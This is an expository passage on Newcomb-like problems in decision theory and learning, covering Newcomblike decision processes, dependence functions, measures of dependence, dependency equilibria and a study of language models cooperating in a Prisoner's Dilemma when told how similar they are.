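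The theorem does not guarantee that a learner will converge. An NDP whose T and R vary continuously with the policy always has a strongly ratifiable policy, but some learners cannot reach it. In Death in Damascus, the strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value never does that. The theorem also assumes continued exploration. A learner that stops trying other acts need only meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. A learner that always takes one box meets this condition trivially, and it can keep getting the large prize because it never observes the payoff from taking both.

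Researchers also study this structure under the name *performative reinforcement learning*. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses a 2023 model in which transitions and rewards depend on the deployed policy. A policy is *performatively stable* if, in the environment it produces, no other policy earns more. It is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces. In the box example, taking both boxes is stable and earns 5, while taking one is optimal and earns 10.

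According to Chen and Huang, earlier work used repeated retraining and aimed only at stable policies. Repeated retraining finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, observes the new environment and starts again. It would switch an agent who takes one box to taking both, and keep it there. Chen and Huang's own algorithm provably reaches the optimal policy if a smoothing term in the agent's objective is strong enough relative to the environment's response.

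Forecasts can have the same weakness. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Such a model can usually make a prediction that is exactly right once it has had its effect, but that prediction may still score arbitrarily badly.

### Careful cars and accurate predictors

Bell and colleagues' leading example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers do not know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so the experiment presumably favours careful driving. A company then puts many such cars on the road and has them always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start to cut in front of them and deny them right of way. Journeys become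 much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. Careful driving corresponds to taking both boxes because it is better on any given day, but other people treat a car worse if that is its policy.

Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example about an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A single theft, committed as a random experiment, might look profitable because the interviewer could not foresee it or might not think it worth punishing. If she adopted a policy of stealing, however, she would not get the job. In both examples, random trials measure what an act does under the existing policy, but the agent needs to know what would happen if it adopted the act as its policy.

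This differs considerably from Lewis's definition. The drivers learned about the cars by reading about them or meeting them on the road, so the company's choice of policy *causes* them to drive as they do. Both causal and evidential decision theorists would take this into account when choosing the company's policy. On a single journey, a car with a known policy gets no evidence about the other drivers from its own act. The two theories therefore need not disagree about either the policy or the act. Neal's requirement that a choice affect no later round or reputation would exclude the case, since the car's problem comes from its reputation.

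The definition also leaves out something that most writers would include. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues say that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor foresees the act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that the environment fails to predict. An ordinary MDP can represent such a problem. With prizes of 5 and 10 and an accuracy of 0.9, the expected rewards are:

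E(one box) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

E(two boxes) = 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6

These figures do not depend on the agent's policy, so a value-based learner would learn to take one box, although it takes both when the predictor responds to policies. An MDP specifies only how often each reward follows each act, so it cannot distinguish Newcomb's problem from Gilbert's game, in which the act influences the mindreader's guess. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can make pseudo-random choices while its source code reveals the probabilities.

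The boundary suits their purpose because it picks out the environments in which a learner that assigns values to acts will overlook the effect of its policy. But a theorem about NDPs does not automatically apply to Nozick's predictor, or to every case in which EDT and CDT conflict.

Some NDPs resemble a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and another then responds to it. Game theorists usually assume that the second player responds optimally. An NDP allows any response, including that of a driver who gives too little thought to the small chance of a serious crash.

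### What the agent would have done

The policy in an NDP also covers situations that may never arise. This brings in several problems on Yudkowsky's list that an act-based test would reject. In one of them, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a person dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once he is in the city, the rescue is certain, and EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. If the driver is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who will not, the expected losses under the two policies are:

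Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Keep the money: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which nobody predicts an act. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability x that it is high. Alice loses x² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, whereas hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob thinks high and low equally likely. But if her policy is to show every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has a high card. Her expected loss is 50 cents if she shows low cards and 25 cents if she never shows a card. Never showing is the best policy, but it is not ratifiable, because she would do better to show a low card once she has it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this game separately from Newcomblike problems, but it fits the definition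 of an NDP, since Bob's response to a hidden card depends on Alice's policy.

An evidential decision theorist faces a related question when a problem has several stages. Everitt and colleagues distinguish conditioning on the next act alone from conditioning on it together with the whole plan for later acts. Suppose a predictor has made a 90 per cent reliable forecast of what an agent will do on Tuesday, and has already filled a box or left it empty accordingly. On Monday someone offers her a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the box is full, and will open the box in front of her that evening whether or not she buys. Before she considers her plans, she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If buying the ticket is no evidence either way, conditioning on the purchase alone gives an expected profit of $10. But because she will see the contents before Tuesday, she plans to take both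 boxes whatever she sees. Given that plan, the probability that the box is full is 0.1, and the ticket has an expected loss of $30.

Everitt and colleagues find only one natural way to extend CDT to problems with several stages, whereas EDT has these two. A definition based on whether EDT and CDT disagree in such a problem must therefore specify which extension of EDT it uses.

### Dependence functions

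Cooper and colleagues use "Newcomblike" for problems in which EDT and CDT come apart, but the formal setting of their 2024 paper is structural. It contains states, some of them final, with a probability distribution for the first one, a set of acts, a rule for moving between states and a utility for each final state. It also contains a number of *dependants*, parts of the environment whose policies depend on the agent's, at least in the agent's own estimation. Each non-final state belongs to one dependant. If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant j has the policy:

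πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀)

Fⱼ is the *dependence function*. The agent chooses a policy, the functions give each dependant a policy, and the dependants draw their acts independently until the problem reaches a final state.

When there are two acts, we can write the function as F(p), where p is the probability that the agent takes the first of them. A constant F describes something unrelated to the agent's policy. With F(p) = p, the dependant is in effect a copy, and the agent's own act enters the model in the same way. Cooper and colleagues also describe a predictor who fills the box with probability 0.75 for an agent who takes one box and 0.25 for an agent who takes both. The straight line between these points is:

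F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The slope of 0.5 equals Lewis's probability difference, 0.75 + 0.75 − 1.

Not every dependence is a straight line. In another of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Theodora has to decide twice, after taking a drug that stops her from remembering the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

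| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that Theodora resembles her but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation gains her 3. Her expected payoff is therefore 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

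| p | F(p) | Dorothea's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.75 |
| 0.88 | 0.807 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 2.08 |

Dorothea has the same expected payoff whether she is certain to cooperate or certain to defect. Theodora cooperates twice with probability 25/36 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and 1/36 if she is certain to defect. The difference of 2/3 equals the payoff ratio, so the example lies exactly on Lewis's threshold. But Dorothea does better than either by cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. When an agent can randomise, finding the best policy therefore requires knowing how the dependant responds to the policies in between, as well as the two conditional reliabilities.

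Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist could reach the best policy by believing she might be a simulation inside one of the dependants. Neal made a similar argument about near-perfect predictors. Here, F(p) is exactly what would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Since Theodora decides twice, there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea would give herself a one in seven chance of being real.

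This construction is exact only when F is a polynomial of a certain kind. In a second version of the story, F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce this function exactly, but using more simulations can approximate any continuous function more closely. Lewis's imperfect replica becomes something like a panel of perfect replicas with some random noise.

Dependence functions make Demski and Garrabrant's question about partial copies precise, since the shape of F describes how the dependence weakens. They don't answer it, because the definition doesn't specify which F corresponds to a given degree of likeness. The definition also doesn't require likeness, so a lesion can have a dependence function if an agent thinks that a policy of smoking is evidence of the lesion.

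### A predictor that reads the policy

Researchers still use the 2021 definition. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites Newcomblike decision processes as a formal model of environments in which other people, institutions or AI systems anticipate an agent's behaviour. Infra-Bayesianism is a method for agents who cannot assign probabilities to every possibility. It represents some of their uncertainty as a set of models, without assigning probabilities to the models, and judges a policy by its lowest expected reward under any model in the set.

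Their version of Newcomb's problem has prizes of 1 and 10. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy, which takes one box with probability p, and forecasts one box with probability:

(1 − α) + (2α − 1)p

This is another linear dependence function, and with α at 0.75 it is the same as the one for Cooper and colleagues' predictor. The expected reward is ten times this probability, plus the small prize for as often as the agent takes both boxes:

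10 × [(1 − α) + (2α − 1)p] + (1 − p)

The reward increases with p if 20α − 11 is positive, so always taking one box is best when α is above 0.55. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold for a payoff ratio of 0.1. If α is 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. If α is exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the best policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no need to consider worst-case values for either. It succeeded because it compared whole policies instead of acts, which any agent with the same information could do without infra-Bayesian methods. The simulations did not test the harder question of whether a learner could discover from its own rewards that a predictor is reading its policy.

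## How the degree of dependence can be measured

Several of the definitions so far count a problem as Newcomb-like however slight the dependence between act and state, so an analyst also needs to measure how strong the dependence is. The many statistical measures of association can differ widely for the same predictor, and some of them change with facts that make no difference to the agent's decision.

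### Five measures of one predictor

Suppose that 1,000 people face the boxes and 10 per cent of them take only one. The predictor is right for 60 per cent of those who take one box and 60 per cent of those who take both.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Take both boxes | 360 | 540 | 900 |

The *agreement rate*, here the predictor's overall accuracy, is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this rate for chance agreement. If the predictor assigned the same forecasts at random, it would be right 56.4 per cent of the time. Its actual accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher, out of a possible 43.6, so kappa is about 0.08.

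The probability difference is 60/100 − 360/900 = 0.2. The *correlation coefficient* multiplies this difference by a factor that depends on how common each choice and each forecast is. If p is the share of people who take one box and q is the share for whom the predictor forecasts it, the coefficient is:

0.2 × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)] = 0.2 × √(0.09 / 0.2436) ≈ 0.12

*Mutual information* measures how much learning the choice reduces uncertainty about the forecast, on average. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Here the uncertainty falls from 0.9815 bits to 0.9710, so the mutual information is about 0.0105 bits.

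The next table shows results for different shares of one-boxers, and then for a predictor that always predicts "two boxes". The last row is the expected value of taking one box minus the expected value of taking both, calculated using EDT and the standard prizes.

| | 10% take one box | 50% take one box | 1% take one box | 10% take one box, always says "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
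| Cohen's kappa | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Undefined |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0105 | 0.0290 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Probability difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| EDT margin for one box | $199,000 | $199,000 | $199,000 | −$1,000 |

Only the probability difference changes in step with the last row. The agreement rate is highest for the predictor whose forecasts are worthless, which is why Levi objected to overall accuracy. The agreement rate stays at 0.6 in the first three columns only because the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of chooser.

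Kappa, correlation and mutual information correctly show no dependence for a worthless predictor, but they also fall when one choice becomes rare. Mutual information, for example, is an average over choosers. If only one person in 100 takes one box, the large change in the probability of each prediction that goes with that choice hardly affects the average. But an agent considering taking one box needs to know what that choice would indicate, however few people make it.

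### Separating strength from stakes

The probability difference is enough when there are two acts and two states. A more general measure comes from subtracting the CDT formula from the EDT formula. With dependency hypotheses K as the states and C for the agent's credence, the difference for an act A is:

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [C(K | A) − C(K)] × V(A and K)

Each term is the change in the probability of a hypothesis when the agent conditions on the act, multiplied by the payoff if that hypothesis is true. The changes add up to zero, since any probability that some hypotheses gain, others must lose. The total amount that moves is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

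D(A) = ½ Σ |C(K | A) − C(K)|

Moving probability from the worst hypothesis to the best one changes the expected value by the whole range of payoffs for that act, and no other move can change it by more. Therefore:

|V(A) − U(A)| ≤ D(A) × (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

An agent who adopts the frequencies in the first table as her own credences thinks the second box is full with probability 0.42. Her values are:

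| | EDT value | CDT value | EDT minus CDT | D(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $600,000 | $420,000 | $180,000 | 0.18 |
| Take both boxes | $401,000 | $421,000 | −$20,000 | 0.02 |

Both gaps are as large as the bound allows, as they always are with two states. The two distances depend on how likely she thinks she is to take one box. If she considered both choices equally likely, each would be 0.1, but they would still add up to the probability difference of 0.2, and EDT would still favour one box by $200,000 more than CDT does. The $200,000 stays the same only because the thousand is worth the same whether or not the million is there. In Death in Damascus, the value of fleeing depends on where Death is, so the difference between the theories varies with how likely the agent thinks she is to flee.

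When there are more than two states, an analyst can compare two acts, A and A′, using the total variation distance between C(K | A) and C(K | A′). With two states, this distance is the absolute difference between either state's probability given A and its probability given A′.

The bound has two factors, so an analyst can report the strength of the dependence separately from the stakes. Suppose that a 90 per cent reliable predictor always puts the million in the opaque box, but uses old banknotes if she predicts that the agent will take one box and new ones if she predicts two. The agent's choice is strong evidence about the notes, with a distance of 0.8 between the two acts, but the agent does not care which notes she gets. With the right payoffs, as Cavalcanti argued, even a tiny dependence can make CDT and EDT conflict. The bound can also rule out a conflict, because if CDT prefers one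 act to another by more than the sum of the bounds for the two acts, EDT must prefer it too.

### Players whose beliefs are entangled

When two people are both deciding, each one's act is a state for the other. Game theorists usually assume that the two acts are independent. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution of a game, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, instead started from a joint probability distribution over both players' acts, which may contain any dependence at all. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act a that has positive probability satisfies the following condition for every alternative a′, and the same holds for the other player:

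Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

Here b ranges over the other player's acts. Each player therefore maximises expected utility conditional on the act, as EDT recommends. Spohn's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. One of its dependency equilibria is:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
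|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Ann defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so she expects 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so she expects 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better, so both can have positive probability. The two probabilities differ by 0.5, which is the ratio of what a player gains by defecting (1) to what the other's cooperation is worth (2). The difference must be 0.5 in every equilibrium of this game in which both players give each act positive probability. Dependency equilibria therefore specify which beliefs are consistent with each other in a game, but they do not measure how alike two actual players are.

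Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* also allows dependence. A mediator draws one cell of the table at random and privately tells each player which act to do. If the mediator tells Ann to cooperate, she thinks there is a 0.75 chance that Bob was told the same. Aumann's test keeps that probability the same when she considers defecting, so she would expect 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. The table is therefore not a correlated equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) rejects correlated equilibria as a model of evidential reasoning because they ignore what a player's deviation would indicate about the others, and adopts dependency equilibria instead.

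Certain cooperation by both players is also a dependency equilibrium, and it is a problem for every measure based on frequencies. All the probability is in one cell, so the agreement rate is 1, the mutual information is zero and the correlation is undefined. Ann cooperates because of what she believes Bob would probably be doing if she defected, but she never defects, so frequencies cannot supply that conditional probability. Spohn defined such probabilities as limits of distributions in which every act has a positive probability. He proved that any pair of acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so the concept allows cooperation but does not predict it.

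Spohn had put the idea aside for years because he doubted that it made sense. If Ann's act depends on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's, there seems to be a causal loop. His answer was that a common cause can produce the dependence. In a later manuscript, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals who have worked together for years and had plenty of time to form entangled beliefs before the police separate them. This explains how dependence could arise, but the criminals would still have to estimate how much of it remains once they are in their cells.

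With more than two players, it also matters who depends on whom. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria between independence and unrestricted dependence, using a graph with a node for each player to specify which dependencies the joint distribution may contain. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove that every dependency equilibrium corresponds to an equilibrium of their theory, in which agents model themselves as part of the environment they predict.

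### A single number for similarity

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked what happens if artificial agents can observe how similar they are. Two people each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives one number that indicates how different the two policies are. In their simplest example, a policy is a threshold θ, and it cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than θ. The reported difference is:

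|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers her threshold to 0.9, her policy defects with probability 0.2, because the threshold has fallen by 0.1 and the reported difference has risen by 0.1. This raises her expected payoff by 0.2. But the reported difference also rises by 0.1 for the other policy, which then defects with probability 0.1 and lowers her expected payoff by 0.3. She therefore does better to keep her threshold at 1, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium if both thresholds are zero or below.

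The reported difference is hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produces it. If the rule always reports the same difference, the only equilibria are those of the original game. With a suitable rule, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what she could secure against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that policies with random starting points usually learned to defect against each other, while policies first trained to cooperate with copies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

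The dependence in this model is causal because a player's choice of threshold changes the number that the other player's policy receives. A causal decision theorist therefore has the same reason as an evidential one to keep the threshold at 1. The signal leads to the same cooperation that EDT recommends between similar agents, but submitting a policy is not a Newcomb-like choice.

### How strongly the world responds to a policy

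In a Newcomblike decision process, the environment responds to the agent's whole policy, so the measure should compare policies. When there are two acts, let p be the probability that the agent takes the first and F(p) the probability that the environment responds favourably. The *sensitivity* is the smallest number L for which, for every pair of policies p and p′:

|F(p) − F(p′)| ≤ L × |p − p′|

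Perdomo and colleagues used a constant of this kind in their 2020 work on performative prediction. L is zero if the environment does not depend on the policy. The table gives L for the dependence functions of Cooper and colleagues and for a predictor who fills the box only for agents who take one box at least half the time.

| Dependence function F(p) | F(1) − F(0) | Sensitivity L |
|---|---|---|
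| 0.25 + 0.5p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ | 0.67 | 1 |
| √(0.8p + 0.1) | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | No finite value |

For a straight line, the sensitivity equals Lewis's probability difference. For the other functions it is larger, because it measures the curve at its steepest. The second function describes the indecisive twin, who responds most to changes around p = 0.5. With the predictor in the last row, an agent near the cut-off could change the contents of the box by altering her policy very slightly.

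Sensitivity also limits how much a change of policy can alter the expected payoff through the response alone. If the response can be favourable or unfavourable, the limit for a change from p to p′ is L × |p − p′| times the range of payoffs. But L is set by the steepest part of the curve, which may be far from any policy the agent would consider. L also does not show whether the policy influences the world or is merely evidence about it.

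### Language models with a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use such information. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Spohn's. They asked each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten trials for each decision.

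When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest rate of cooperation, 70 per cent, at a score of 80 per cent, and went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout.

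These turning points are hard to interpret because the score is ambiguous. In Kundu and colleagues' model, b is the probability that the other agent joins in, instead of keeping its original strategy, when this one changes its strategy. Cooperation is the only equilibrium in this game if b is above 0.5. Here b works as a probability difference, although it sounds like an agreement rate. If the other agent would otherwise defect, it cooperates with probability b when this agent cooperates and with probability zero when this agent defects. If "60 per cent similar" instead means that the two acts match with probability 0.6 whichever act the agent chooses, the probability difference is only 0.2, and EDT recommends cooperating only if the score is above 75 per cent.

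The models' written reasoning contained both interpretations. Models that calculated expected values usually assumed that an agent who did not copy them would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite. An earlier wording, "you are X% similar to your opponent", had produced at least three readings, so Kundu and colleagues revised it to refer to how the agents reason about the same strategic problem.

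The models responded to the stakes. When the other agent's cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points instead of 2, the threshold for b fell to 0.2 or 0.1, and three of the five models tested cooperated almost always once the similarity score reached between 10 and 30 per cent. The wording of the instructions also affected cooperation. Google's Gemma 4 cooperated at high similarity scores, but when the instructions gave the same information as a percentage of difference, it cooperated only when the difference was 0 per cent.

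Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores. They gave five models 150 questions from each of four sets and, for each pair, used the *answer-match rate*:

number of questions with the same answer / number of questions

One set consisted of the Newcomb-like questions that Oesterheld and others had published in 2024. Two agents who answer these at random agree 34.1 per cent of the time, because many questions have only two or three options. The corresponding figure is 49.4 per cent for a set of moral dilemmas with two options each, and zero for an expert-level exam. A raw score of 60 per cent therefore means different things. Applying the same correction as kappa to the Newcomb-like questions gives:

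(0.60 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.39

For the moral dilemmas, the corrected score would be only 0.21.

The five models agreed on at least 62 per cent of the questions in every set except the exam. They then used these agreement scores when playing each other in a game where mutual cooperation earned 2 and mutual defection 1. Their average payoff was 1.73 with scores from the moral dilemmas, 1.71 from a personality test, 1.43 from the Newcomb-like questions and 1.02 from the exam. When the models instead rated one another's similarity from their answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on the exam, and the average payoff with those scores rose to 1.62.

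In another test, Kundu and colleagues assigned scores and varied only their supposed source, which made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which carried no information about either agent. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly dismissed those scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the sequences matched completely. These controls make it doubtful that cooperation at high scores comes from a sound estimate of how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues chose the models partly for their low cost, and they note that future models may examine the source of a score more critically.

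### From past answers to the present choice

An estimate of dependence can change completely with the population used to calculate it. For example, a population of 1,000 could consist of a group of 420 people, 60 of whom take one box, and a group of 580, 40 of whom do. If the predictor forecast one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, the results would match the first table in this section. The probability difference would be 0.2 for the whole population and zero within each group. As with Neal's categories, which figure an agent should use depends on what she knows about her group and how the predictor treats it.

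The small sample adds to the uncertainty, because only 100 people in that table take one box. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.3, which is still far above the threshold for the standard prizes. But Lewis's threshold is so low that one could hardly ever establish from a record that a predictor falls below it, because measuring the difference to within about 0.001 would take some two million observations of each choice. So for weak predictors, whether EDT and CDT conflict will depend mostly on what the agent believed before seeing the record.

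Two agents can also agree on most past questions without any dependence between them. If each gives the more popular answer to a two-option question 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they agree on 82 per cent of questions. They would look closely linked if compared with agents who answer at random, but neither would learn anything about the other from her own answer. The same was true of Sobel's prisoner, who was nearly sure of a match on separate grounds.

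Agents that are similar in general may still differ in the choice at hand. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 mini gave the same answers to most questions outside the exam, but when told that their similarity score is 90 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini cooperates and GPT defects. Telling the agents the score may also change the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

Testing the agents on the same game with the same information would be more relevant, but the rate at which their acts match would not be enough to measure dependence. Suppose that two copies of a model each cooperate with probability 0.7 and draw their acts independently. Their acts match 58 per cent of the time, whether or not one copy's choice of a probability is evidence about the other's. To measure that dependence, a researcher would have to vary the game or the instructions and record whether the two copies' probabilities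 change together.
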